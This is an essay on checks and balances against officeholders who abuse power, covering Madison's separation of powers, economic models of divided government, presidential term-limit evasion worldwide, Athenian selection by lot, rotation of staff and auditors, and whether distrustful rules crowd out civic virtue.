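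A Pennsylvania council met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had obeyed the state constitution. It found that the legislature had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, violated the right to trial by jury, and passed many bills without first printing them for the public. Members from both sides accepted most of these facts. Madison blamed the war for some breaches and the government's bad design for the rest.

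Madison worried most about legislatures, because they control public money and the limits of their powers are vague. He thought a president who exceeded his powers would be easy to detect. Complaints today more often concern presidents, partly because Congress has given them broad powers by statute.

In the next two essays Madison opposed asking the public to settle disputes between departments. He thought frequent appeals would weaken respect for the constitution, and that legislators would dominate any convention because they were numerous and well known. Appeals at fixed intervals had failed in Pennsylvania, where the council split into the same two camps on nearly every question.

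The solution in *Federalist 51* was to have each department defend itself against the others. To make this possible, Madison wanted the members of each department to have little say in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. The Constitution accordingly stops Congress from changing a president's salary during a term or cutting a judge's. Because the legislature was the strongest body, he wanted it split into two houses that voters chose in different ways. He thought the president, as the weaker party, needed a veto, but he doubted that it should be absolute, since a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it in a crisis. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of each house can override a veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can sustain one.

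### Jailing an editor

Suppose a president wants to imprison a newspaper editor who has embarrassed him. Other people can stop him at many points:

1. **Congress** must have made the editor's conduct a crime before the editor did it. The Constitution bars Congress from punishing past acts with a new law and from convicting a named person by statute.
2. **The Senate** votes on the federal prosecutor for each district. The attorney general can appoint a temporary one for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose.
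3. **A magistrate** must approve a search of the editor's home.
4. **A grand jury** of up to 23 citizens hears the prosecutor's evidence, and at least 12 must agree to a charge.
5. **The trial judge** can dismiss a charge that violates the freedom of the press or that the prosecutor brought out of spite.
6. **The trial jury** must convict unanimously.
7. **Appeal judges** can overturn the conviction.
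8. **Congress** can question the officials involved, refuse them money or remove them. Removal takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

To get someone convicted and have the conviction upheld on appeal, the president needs the cooperation of a prosecutor, 12 grand jurors, a trial judge, 12 jurors and two of three appeal judges. Not counting the police and the magistrate, that is 28 people, of whom he can dismiss only the prosecutor.

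Several of these checks worked in late 2025. President Trump had publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. The prosecutor for eastern Virginia left under pressure, and his replacement, Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, obtained charges against both. In November a judge dismissed the cases because the attorney general's 120-day power to fill the post had already run out under Halligan's predecessor. The Justice Department appealed, and in December two grand juries declined to re-indict James.

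The 28 people protect the editor much less if he has broken some law. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned that a prosecutor could pick a person first and then search the law books for an offence. Every later participant could then act honestly and still help jail the editor for the wrong reason. The president can also do a good deal of harm without a trial, since the target of an investigation loses money and sleep even if no charge follows.

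### When dividing power helps

Dividing power badly can be worse for voters than leaving it with a single ruler. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, modelled politicians who want to keep tax money for themselves and voters who can only re-elect or dismiss them. They concluded that dividing power helps voters when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy.

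A simplified numerical example shows why. Suppose that a government can raise at most 100 in taxes each term and that public services cost 40. Voters can see what politicians take. A politician values money received next term at 60 per cent of the same amount now, so taking *R* every term is worth *R*(1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 2.5*R*.

A single ruler could take all 100 and lose office. To give him a reason to behave well instead, voters have to let him keep an amount *R* each term such that 2.5*R* = 100, so *R* = 40.

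**Two bodies that can each tax and spend alone.** Either body could take everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *R*. Voters must therefore allow each body an *R* that satisfies 2.5*R* = 100 − *R*, which is about 28.6, so the two together cost about 57. A companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), calls this a "common pool" problem.

When a president sets taxes and a legislature spends them, the president gains nothing from higher taxes, because the legislature would take the extra money. If he enjoys office at all, he will raise only what voters will tolerate. The legislature can steal at most the 40 + *R* he has raised. Voters need to allow it an *R* that satisfies 2.5*R* = 40 + *R*, so *R* is about 26.7.

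| Arrangement | Politicians take per term | Taxes per term |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 40 | 80 |
| Two bodies, each able to act alone | 57 | 97 |
| President taxes, legislature spends | 27 | 67 |

The third arrangement works only if the two bodies don't collude. Together they could raise the full 100, share it and leave office. The legislature's honest income is worth 2.5 × 26.7, or about 67, so it could give the president up to about 33 without losing out. If he values keeping his office at less than that, the legislature can buy his help, and voters again face something close to a single ruler.

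Division may also inform voters, because officials know things that voters don't. In the example, a president with no share in the spoils has reason to announce that the legislature has inflated the cost of a road. But *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), a third paper by the same economists, also finds drawbacks to division. It compares presidential systems with parliamentary ones, in which the executive depends on a majority of legislators. In its model, parliamentary governments waste more and tax more but come closer to providing the public services people need.

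### Party loyalty

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties undid this plan almost at once. Members of Congress want to win re-election and see the policies they favour become law. Neither goal gives them much reason to care about the power of Congress itself, and both give them reasons to support a president of their own party. On this view, the United States has strong checks when different parties control the branches and weak ones when a single party controls them all. In the example above, the president and the legislature could collude without a bribe if one party controlled both.

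*Separation of Powers and the Size of Government in the U.S. States* (De Magalhães and Ferrero, 2012) models governors who can strike single items from a state budget. In the model, this power divides control over the budget effectively only when the governor is not aligned with the legislature.

The objection is largely right about Congress, but it has limits. Between 1969 and 2026 a single party held the presidency and both houses of Congress for only about 18 of 58 years. Federal judges also serve for life, so they don't need a party to keep their jobs, though presidents try to choose judges who share their views. A constitution can also give power to the opposition, which already has a motive to resist the government. In Germany a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the main house of parliament, can force it to open an inquiry, so a governing majority cannot block an investigation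 of its own ministers. Levinson and Pildes favour this kind of remedy.

### Why voters remove checks

Voters sometimes remove checks themselves. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and gave President Hugo Chávez more power. Voters approved similar constitutions in Ecuador in 2008, with 64 per cent in favour, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61 per cent. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue that such votes can be reasonable where a rich elite can buy politicians.

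In their model a poor majority elects a president who cares about its welfare but also wants money. Suppose taxes bring in 100. An unchecked president keeps 20 and gives the poor 80. The rich can't profitably bribe him, because he already has the policy and the money he wants, and compensating him for a change would cost them more than they would gain. With checks, the legislature stops him from keeping anything, so the poor should get all 100. But a president who makes nothing from office is cheap to buy. If the rich manage to organize, they can pay him a modest sum to send the whole 100 their way. With a 10 per cent chance of this, the poor expect 90 and should keep the checks. With a 30 per cent chance they expect 70 and do better with the thief. (If the president cares more strongly about the poor, a bribe buys only a partial cut in their benefits.)

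The evidence for this explanation is a set of case studies in which presidents and their supporters complained that an oligarchy controlled the legislature. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no president told voters that checks made him cheaper to buy. The model also covers only one term, so the president never gets the chance to change the rules for the next election. This is a major omission, since by most independent accounts Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost the 2024 presidential election and stayed in office anyway.

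Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, doubt that fear of the rich explains every case in which voters give up checks. Alberto Fujimori shut down Peru's congress in 1992 with the support of 71 per cent of people polled, and Carlos Menem weakened Argentina's courts. Both presidents were popular and pursued market reforms that the elites wanted. Forteza and colleagues propose that voters give up checks when gridlock in the legislature blocks a reform they want.

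In a 2019 experiment in Uruguay, 243 people each played a voter in 14 situations. In each one, an executive and a legislature separately proposed either a reform or no change. Some politicians always favoured reform, some always opposed it, and unbiased ones proposed whatever was actually best. Participants knew which kind they faced but usually not whether the reform was good. They then chose between two rules. Under checks and balances, a reform needed the support of both bodies. Under special powers, the executive's proposal was adopted, but the participant paid a cost representing corruption, which was 24 in most sessions. A wrong policy cost the participant 80.

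If both politicians are biased, their proposals carry no information, and participants have only the odds to go on. With a 90 per cent chance that the reform is good, overriding the legislature gains 80 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 24 = 40 on average. With a 20 per cent chance it loses 72. When there was no gridlock, special powers could only cost money, and participants chose them about 10 per cent of the time. Gridlock raised that share in every case:

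| Gridlock | Average gain from special powers at a cost of 24 | Rise in share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased executive wants reform, biased legislature blocks it | +56 | 49 points |
| Both biased, reform probably good | +40 | 31 points |
| Both biased, reform probably bad | −72 | 19 points |
| Biased executive wants reform, unbiased legislature blocks it | −104 | 10 points |

Participants did respond to their interests, since support for special powers fell with the expected gain. But a sizeable minority paid to remove the check even when an unbiased legislature was blocking a reform certain to harm them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, because participants answered nearly 88 per cent of the factual questions correctly at the start of this stage.

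The experiment is weaker evidence about real voters. The researchers asked participants in every situation whether there was gridlock, which may have suggested that the aim was to remove it. Most sessions also used neutral labels such as "rule 1" and "rule 2". Support for special powers was slightly lower in a version with political wording, though the difference could be due to chance. The 19-point rise also loses statistical significance if the analysis treats people in the same session as a group. On the other hand, Forteza and colleagues note that real presidents exert much more pressure than a questionnaire does.

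A constitution can protect its checks from a temporary majority by making them hard to remove. As Bolivia's president, Evo Morales wanted a single-house legislature and the right to run for re-election indefinitely. He got neither in the 2009 constitution, because his party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constitutional assembly to act alone. This protection also keeps bad checks in place, and a public that can't change a rule lawfully may support a president who breaks it.

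### Two disputes over money

The American Constitution gives Congress control of taxes and spending. In 2025 President Trump claimed much of that control over both, while his party held the House and Senate.

Early in 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drugs and trade, and used a 1977 emergency law to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. Congress could once end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and needs two-thirds of each house to override him. The Senate voted several times in 2025 to end emergencies behind the tariffs. The law also requires the House to vote within a set number of days, but Republican leaders there passed a rule under which the days did not count. The House did vote to end the emergency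 concerning Canada in February 2026, by 219 to 211, far short of two-thirds.

The courts were the effective check on President Trump's tariffs. Importers sued, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority, so party loyalty does not easily explain the ruling. But by then the tariffs had been in force for about a year and importers had paid more than $100 billion, and the ruling did not settle how they would get it back. Trump immediately turned to another law, which allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

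**Foreign aid.** Under a 1974 law, a president who doesn't want to spend money that Congress has approved can ask Congress to cancel it, and may withhold it for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must spend it. In July 2025, both houses voted to cancel about $9 billion at Trump's request. In late August he asked them to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid, which was due to expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up. Congress's auditors had already said that using a late request to withhold money until it expires is illegal.

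Congress did not vote on the request. A federal judge ordered the government to spend the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let it withhold $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the 1974 law probably prevented the aid groups from suing. The law does allow the head of the auditing office to sue, but he did not before the deadline. The Supreme Court's order was provisional, but the money expired four days after it was issued.

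The importers had a clear right to sue over taxes they had paid, while the aid groups were trying to enforce a duty that the government owed mainly to Congress. Congress had written the 1974 law so that the money must be spent if it did not act on a president's request to cancel the spending, but Trump timed his request so that the money would be cancelled if Congress did not act.

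## Term limits and rotation of office

A term limit ends an officeholder's authority on a known date unless other people act to extend it, a design called default expiry. The deadline works against the officeholder, whereas the foreign-aid deadline meant Trump could cancel the money by waiting.

A term limit works without anyone judging the officeholder's conduct, because good and bad presidents alike must leave. A veto, by contrast, protects people only if its holder notices a bad act and is willing to block it. A term limit also shortens the time a president has to fill the courts and agencies with people who owe him their jobs. Violations are hard to hide, because anyone can work out when he must leave. But a term limit does not restrict what he does before then.

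Term limits matter because sitting presidents usually win re-election. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) reports that Latin American presidents who sought a second consecutive term between 1998 and 2006 had a 90 per cent chance of winning. In African elections between 1992 and 2006, sitting presidents won 93 per cent of the time, while new candidates from an outgoing president's party won only 52 per cent. Fraud and intimidation explain part of that gap, which was narrower in the more democratic African countries, at 64 against 50 per cent. These figures probably overstate how much being in office helps, because presidents who expect to lose may not run.

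### Selection by lot in Athens

Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC had much shorter term limits than most modern republics, and it filled most offices by lot. The Council of 500, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly, took 50 members from each of ten tribes. They served for a year, and no man could serve more than twice in his life. Each day one councillor, chosen by lot, served as chairman and held the state seal and the keys to the treasuries. No one could hold this position twice. Rome also replaced its chief magistrates every year, but it elected them.

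Choosing officials by lot makes a personal following useless for winning office. A faction that includes a fifth of the men willing to serve might win most of the seats in an election if its rivals were split. By lot it can expect about 100 of the 500 seats, and its chance of getting 150 or more is less than one in a million.

The Athenians also used the lot to protect their courts from bribery. An important public case might come before 501 jurors, from a pool of 6,000 citizens sworn in for the year. Anyone who knew in advance which jurors would sit could secure a majority by bribing 251 of them. In the fourth century, officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial. A briber then needed about 3,000 members of the pool, twelve times as many, to have an even chance of a majority.

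Athens chose most officials by lot, but new officials had to pass a hearing on their eligibility, and auditors examined their accounts when they left office. Citizens elected their generals and could re-elect them without limit, presumably because a bad general could lose a war. Pericles, a leading Athenian statesman of the fifth century BC, was elected general for about fifteen years in a row.

### How presidents stay on

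Modern limits are looser. Dixon and Landau calculated that in 2019, 57 per cent of countries with presidential or semi-presidential systems permanently barred presidents from office after two terms, and 8 per cent did so after one. Another 15 per cent required presidents to leave after one or two terms but let them return later. Only 16 per cent had no limit, and in many of those a president had removed it.

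*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of how presidents get round these limits. It aims to cover every president since 2000 whose last permitted term was due to end by August 2018, and includes 234 cases in 106 countries. Some presidents are counted more than once, such as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, who reached his limit in 2006, had it extended, and reached the new one in 2010.

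In 60 of these cases, someone tried to extend the president's time in office or, in a few, to help a past or future president. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term made an attempt. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did. Of the 60 attempts, 46 involved leaders who had first won office in a democratic election.

Forty of the attempts succeeded. Versteeg and colleagues sorted them by main method:

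| Main method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Times used as a second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | about 60% | none listed |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | 100% | 3 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 83% | 4 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | 33% | 1 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1 |

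Nine presidents combined two methods of evading term limits, and all nine succeeded. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola postponed elections for ten years after his term should have ended in 2002, citing the aftermath of civil war. A new constitution in 2010 also reset his term count.

A president could not use these rates to work out which method would be best for him. Three delayed elections and five new constitutions are too few to show that either method is reliable, and presidents choose the method that suits their position. All 16 proposals to abolish the limit passed, while 11 of the 15 proposals to add just one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that stronger presidents ask for more. A weak president who proposed abolishing the limit would probably fail too.

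Presidents who try to keep power by installing a successor usually fail, because the successor no longer needs them once in office. Vladimir Putin succeeded in Russia, where the constitution then allowed only two consecutive terms. He served as prime minister under President Dmitry Medvedev from 2008 and returned to the presidency in 2012. In Guatemala, where the constitution barred a president's close relatives from succeeding him, Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom in 2011 so that she could run. The Supreme Court ruled that the divorce was a way to get around the ban and kept her off the ballot.

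None of the 60 attempts to evade term limits relied on ignoring the constitution. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, had identified nine leaders who ignored theirs between 1870 and 1993. Modern authoritarian leaders usually want to look lawful, and staying on after a fixed date would be an obvious breach. Versteeg and colleagues point out that China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, but amended the presidential term limit in 2018 before Xi Jinping reached it.

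Some attempts to get around term limits had little legal basis. In 2009, Niger's constitutional court ruled that President Mamadou Tandja could not hold a referendum to extend his time in office, because the constitution made its term limit unamendable. Tandja dissolved parliament, replaced the judges and ruled by decree, using emergency powers that required parliament's approval. He won the referendum, but the army overthrew him in February 2010.

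### Crowds and courts

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed. Public resistance stopped twelve, the president's own party stopped two, and a court stopped one.

In 2014, President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had ruled for 27 years and seemed to have enough votes in parliament to extend his rule. Tens of thousands protested, some burned the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign. In Paraguay, protesters set fire to part of the Congress in 2017 after the Senate passed an amendment that would have let President Horacio Cartes run again. Cartes then announced that he would not run. In Malawi, a proposal to abolish presidential term limits fell three votes short of two-thirds in 2002. Churches, students, foreign donors and business people then united against President Bakili Muluzi, and his next proposal, for one extra term, never got out of committee.

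In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third consecutive term for President Álvaro Uribe. Seven of the nine judges found faults in the procedure, and five also held that so large a change would replace the constitution, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Uribe obeyed the ruling, although one report put his approval rating at 90 per cent.

Courts more often helped the president, and they played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. A president who has served two terms has often appointed many of the judges, and he may also threaten them. When Burundi's constitutional court was deciding in 2015 whether President Pierre Nkurunziza could run a third time, its vice-president refused to sign the ruling in his favour and fled to Rwanda. He said several judges had changed their votes after receiving death threats. Others disputed his account.

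Protesters have some advantages over judges in enforcing term limits. An amendment to lift the limits, especially one that needs a referendum, gives separate opposition groups a common target. Presidents also overestimate their popularity, because people who fear a government tell pollsters that they like it. Even a small protest can show people how many others share their opposition, which gives the president's allies reason to abandon him.

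Versteeg and colleagues conclude that people opposing a president's attempt to evade term limits should put their effort into mass movements rather than rely on courts. That is good advice where the president controls the judges, but their count leaves out presidents who never tried to evade a limit because they expected a court to stop them. Mass movements can also fail, as in Cameroon in 2008, when President Paul Biya's security forces killed dozens of people during riots and parliament abolished the term limit anyway.

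Ginsburg and colleagues are more optimistic. They studied constitutions over a much longer period and concluded that term limits are "surprisingly effective" in democracies. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since about two-thirds of the presidents in the later study left on time. Neither study can show how many left because of the limit. George Washington stepped down after two terms although no rule required it, and the custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940.

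Ginsburg and colleagues also suggest thinking of a term limit as a default that a leader can overcome with enough public support. This makes sense where people can freely say no, but much less in a country like Rwanda, where officials reported that 98.9 per cent of voters had approved the change that let President Paul Kagame run again.

### Stricter rules and softer ones

Constitution drafters can make a term limit harder to amend by requiring a larger legislative majority. Burundi's constitution required an unusually high four-fifths of the National Assembly to approve changes, and in 2014 President Nkurunziza's amendment fell one vote short. But the four-fifths requirement applied only to amendments, so he turned to the constitutional court.

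Honduras had one of the strictest presidential term limits in the world. Its constitution allowed a single four-year term, declared that rule unamendable, and removed from office anyone who proposed changing it. The army expelled President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 for planning a referendum that his opponents saw as a first step towards re-election. Less than six years later, the supreme court abolished the limit, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term. Dixon and Landau conclude that very strict limits can encourage presidents to look for ways around them.

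They attribute this to an "end game" problem. A president who can never return to office has little to gain by leaving. He loses his power and privileges, and may lose his protection from prosecution. Hernández left office in January 2022, and within weeks Honduran police arrested him to face drug charges in the United States. In many new democracies a party exists mainly to support one leader, so the party also prefers that he stay.

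Dixon and Landau therefore favour the softer limit, which makes presidents leave but lets them run again after a gap. The chance to return gives presidents a reason to leave peacefully, and they have to fight their next election without the advantages of office. Meanwhile, other politicians in their party can build reputations. Chile has this kind of limit, and Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera alternated in the presidency from 2006 to 2022, each serving two nonconsecutive terms.

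Putin left the presidency under the same kind of rule and kept control. Dixon and Landau acknowledge the danger of such "shadow presidents" and propose giving former presidents attractive non-partisan roles and barring their relatives and close associates from holding the office for them. Even so, a president who plans to come back has a motive to choose a weak successor and keep control of the party. The softer limit looks best where parties and courts are already fairly independent, though such countries also have the least trouble with strict limits.

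Another option is to let a president change the rule only for his successors. Ginsburg and colleagues found a version of this in Bolivia's constitution of 1880. Zimbabwe adopted one in 2013, under which an amendment extending the time a person may hold an office does not apply to anyone who has already held it. In February 2026, Zimbabwe's cabinet nevertheless approved a bill to lengthen presidential terms from five years to seven, which would keep President Emmerson Mnangagwa in office until 2030 instead of 2028. The government argued that it was changing the length of a term, not the limit on the number of terms. Versteeg and colleagues had found four attempts to lengthen terms, two of which succeeded.

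### Evasions since 2018

Several more presidents have stayed on since Versteeg and colleagues finished counting. Xi began a third term in 2023. Russian voters approved amendments in 2020 that reset Putin's term count and could keep him in office until 2036. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire won a fourth term in October 2025, having argued that he could run because the constitution adopted in 2016 had reset his count.

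In Latin America, the same president has often tried more than once to get past a term limit. Hugo Chávez lost a referendum on abolishing Venezuela's limit in 2007 and won another in 2009. In Bolivia, the constitutional court did not count Evo Morales's first term because it came before a new constitution. He lost a referendum on a further term in 2016, but the next year the court removed the limit, which let him run again. Mass protests over a disputed election drove him from office in 2019. The court reversed itself in 2023, and he could not run in 2025.

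In El Salvador, the new legislative majority of President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021. That September, their replacements ruled that he could seek a second consecutive term, which several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid. He won that term in 2024.

His party then changed the rule for constitutional amendments. Previously, one legislature had to approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next, after an election, had to ratify it by two-thirds. From January 2025 a single legislature could amend the constitution with a three-quarters vote. This raised the required majority but removed voters' chance to elect a different legislature before an amendment took effect. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted by 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen terms from five years to six, and bring the next presidential election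 forward to 2027.

Protecting a term limit also requires protecting the amendment rule, because a party that can change that rule can first lower the number of people who must collude to pass an amendment, and then remove the limit.

Chad's parliament amended its constitution in October 2025, replacing five-year presidential terms, renewable once, with seven-year terms renewable indefinitely. The president, Mahamat Idriss Déby, had taken power in 2021 when his father, who had ruled for three decades, died. Togo kept its limit on presidents, but a constitution adopted in 2024 made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave its powers to a new head of government with no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, moved into the new post in May 2025.

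Senegal is a recent counterexample. In February 2024, President Macky Sall postponed the election for his successor by several months, which would have kept him in office past the end of his term. People protested, the constitutional council annulled the postponement, and an opposition candidate won in March. When the public is already protesting, courts may be more useful than they appear from the figures up to 2018.

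### The American limit

The Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, provides that "no person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Repealing it would require the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states could block repeal. In January 2025 Representative Andy Ogles proposed an amendment to let a president serve a third term unless the first two had been consecutive. This would have allowed a third term for Donald Trump but not for Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. The proposal has no realistic prospect of passing.

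The debate has centred on the word "elected". Some scholars argue that a president who has won two elections could still return to office by succession, if he became vice-president and the new president resigned. Versteeg and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme that the Yale law professor Akhil Reed Amar set out in 2008. Two politicians would swap the presidency and vice-presidency through resignations and appointments, and one of them could hold power for up to sixteen years without winning more than two presidential elections.

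The main argument against the loophole is that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from being vice-president. Defenders of the loophole answer that a two-term president is barred from being elected president again, but not from holding the office. The stricter reading seems better, because the Twenty-Second Amendment was meant to stop presidents from serving as long as Roosevelt had. No court has decided the question.

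Trump told NBC in March 2025 that he was not joking about a third term and that there were "methods" for getting one. That October he dismissed the idea of returning to office through the vice presidency as "too cute" and said it was clear he was not allowed to run. It is also uncertain who would stop an ineligible candidate. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that states could not keep Trump off the ballot under the constitutional ban on insurrectionists, but it didn't say whether states could enforce a presidential term limit.

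### Moving staff between posts

Employers rotate staff to break up corrupt partnerships before they become established. A bribe is risky because the briber can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing. The official often keeps his side of the deal only because he hopes for more bribes.

Suppose each bribe is worth 10 to an official and each favour costs him 6 in effort and risk, so an honoured deal leaves him 4. If he takes a bribe without doing the favour, he keeps 10 once and gets no more bribes. Let *p* be the chance, after each deal, that he and the briber will deal again. Honouring every deal is then worth 4/(1 − *p*) to him on average, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 0.6. When *p* is 0.6, they can expect two or three deals in all. On these figures, rotation stops the bribery only if an official moves on after two or three deals with the same person, whereas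 a customs inspector who sees an importer every week for two years has time for about a hundred.

In an experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation with a bribery game in which a favour for the briber harmed everyone else. In one version, bribers and officials stayed together for the whole game. In the other, Abbink matched each briber with a different official in every round. Rotation cut the average bribe by almost half and the number of harmful favours by about two-thirds, though a few officials still returned favours to strangers.

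The experiment gave participants a new partner in every round, which is far more rotation than any office could manage, so it probably shows the most that rotation can achieve. There is little evidence from real workplaces to correct this estimate. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, a 2021 systematic review, found only 29 experiments on anti-corruption measures of any kind, 25 of them in laboratories.

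Rotation can make corruption worse if the person who controls the postings is corrupt. In the early 1980s Robert Wade, who studied irrigation in southern India, found that engineers were paying superiors and politicians for good postings. A posting usually lasted about two years, so an engineer had to recover the price quickly by taking money from contractors and farmers. Frequent moves gave his superiors more postings to sell. Frequent rotation also leaves an office with less experienced staff, and a superior can use it to punish an honest official.

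Compulsory leave gives an employer some of the same protection at much lower cost. Since 1996 the Federal Reserve has advised American banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden, so whoever fills in may discover them. Jérôme Kerviel took only four days off in 2007 and later said his managers should have seen this as a warning.

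### Changing the auditor

An accounting firm that has audited a company for decades has a lot to lose by offending it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for its entire existence and earned $52 million from it in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years, although the firm can keep the client indefinitely. In 2014 the European Union went further and required banks, insurers and listed companies to change firms, generally after ten years, though member states may allow up to twenty if the company puts the contract out to tender.

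A new audit partner looks at the accounts afresh but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. A new firm has no past approvals to defend, and the old firm knows that a rival will soon read its files. However, the new firm also knows less about the company. Italy has required audit firms to rotate since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17 per cent more hours than their predecessors, for fees about 16 per cent lower, and later raised their fees. By the researchers' measures, companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change than in later years.

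In 2011, American regulators considered requiring companies to rotate their audit firms. Companies and accounting firms objected to the cost, the House of Representatives voted to forbid the requirement in 2013, and the regulators dropped the idea.

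## What these safeguards cost honest officeholders

Structural safeguards mostly burden honest people, because most officeholders are honest. In Italy, honest auditors work most of the extra hours that rotation requires. Scientists on the Manhattan Project complained that secrecy wasted their talent. Divided government brings gridlock. Employers can also lose their staff's goodwill and experience, and some safeguards make abuse easier.

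### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey thinks following Hume's maxim can help make it true. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he argues that laws built on distrust may destroy the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state. Someone who pays her taxes partly from a sense of duty may start paying only what she can't avoid if the tax office treats her as a suspect. Economists call this loss of good motives crowding out. Frey accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter people who would exploit it, but wants it to convey trust as well.

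Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) object that the argument for planning around the worst case ignores the effect of strict rules on civic virtue. How much this effect matters depends on how much harm the rules prevent. Suppose 1 officeholder in 100 is a knave, and strict rules prevent 90 per cent of the harm a knave can do. The rules would then do more harm than good only if they turned more than 9 other officeholders in every 100 into knaves. If the rules prevented only 20 per cent of the harm, the threshold would be 1 in 400.

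Moderately enforced rules may therefore be the worst kind. In a model and a laboratory experiment, Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was moderate. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they trust, so being trustworthy is an advantage. Moderate enforcement makes it safe enough to deal with strangers, but the threat of punishment is too weak to deter cheating.

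In a survey of the evidence, Frey concludes that crowding out is real and sometimes outweighs the ordinary effect of a price. His best-known case is a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. In 1993 he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept the waste, and about 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25 per cent. In Haifa, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended.

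These cases involve payments and fines. Some parents treat a fine for lateness as a price and decide to pay it. A vault with two locks sets no price for theft, so a teller can't take the locks as permission to steal. Strict rules can also protect honest people, who might otherwise lose promotions or elections to rivals who cheat.

Other writers accept Frey's worry and would design for mixed motives. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1996 that good institutions should be sensitive to the whole range of people's motives, including high-minded ones. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed designing for the people who already comply, then adding protection against the others. He would first screen for suitable people, then use mild sanctions such as colleagues' approval or disapproval, and keep severe penalties for those who still misbehave. The economist Julian Le Grand called public-spirited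 people knights and self-interested people knaves, and wanted incentives that work on both. One of his examples was a British scheme of the 1990s that let family doctors keep what they saved from their budgets if they spent it on their practices. This helped patients as well as doctors who owned their buildings.

Pettit's approach suits offices where a first offence does limited damage, such as a tax inspectorate that can start with a warning letter. It can't replace the second key in a missile control centre, because nobody can escalate after the first offence.

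### The hidden costs of control

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people work less willingly for someone who controls them. They paired each "principal", who stood for an employer, with an "agent", who stood for a worker. The agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session.

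Imposing a minimum can only help against purely selfish agents, who give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. But most agents were not purely selfish, and most of those gave less when the principal controlled them.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
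| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

Principals who imposed the lowest minimum got about 24 points on average, but would have got about 50 by trusting the agent. Those who imposed the highest minimum did almost as well as they would have by trusting the agent, because it forced selfish agents to give almost as much as the others gave freely. Agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when a principal chose to impose it.

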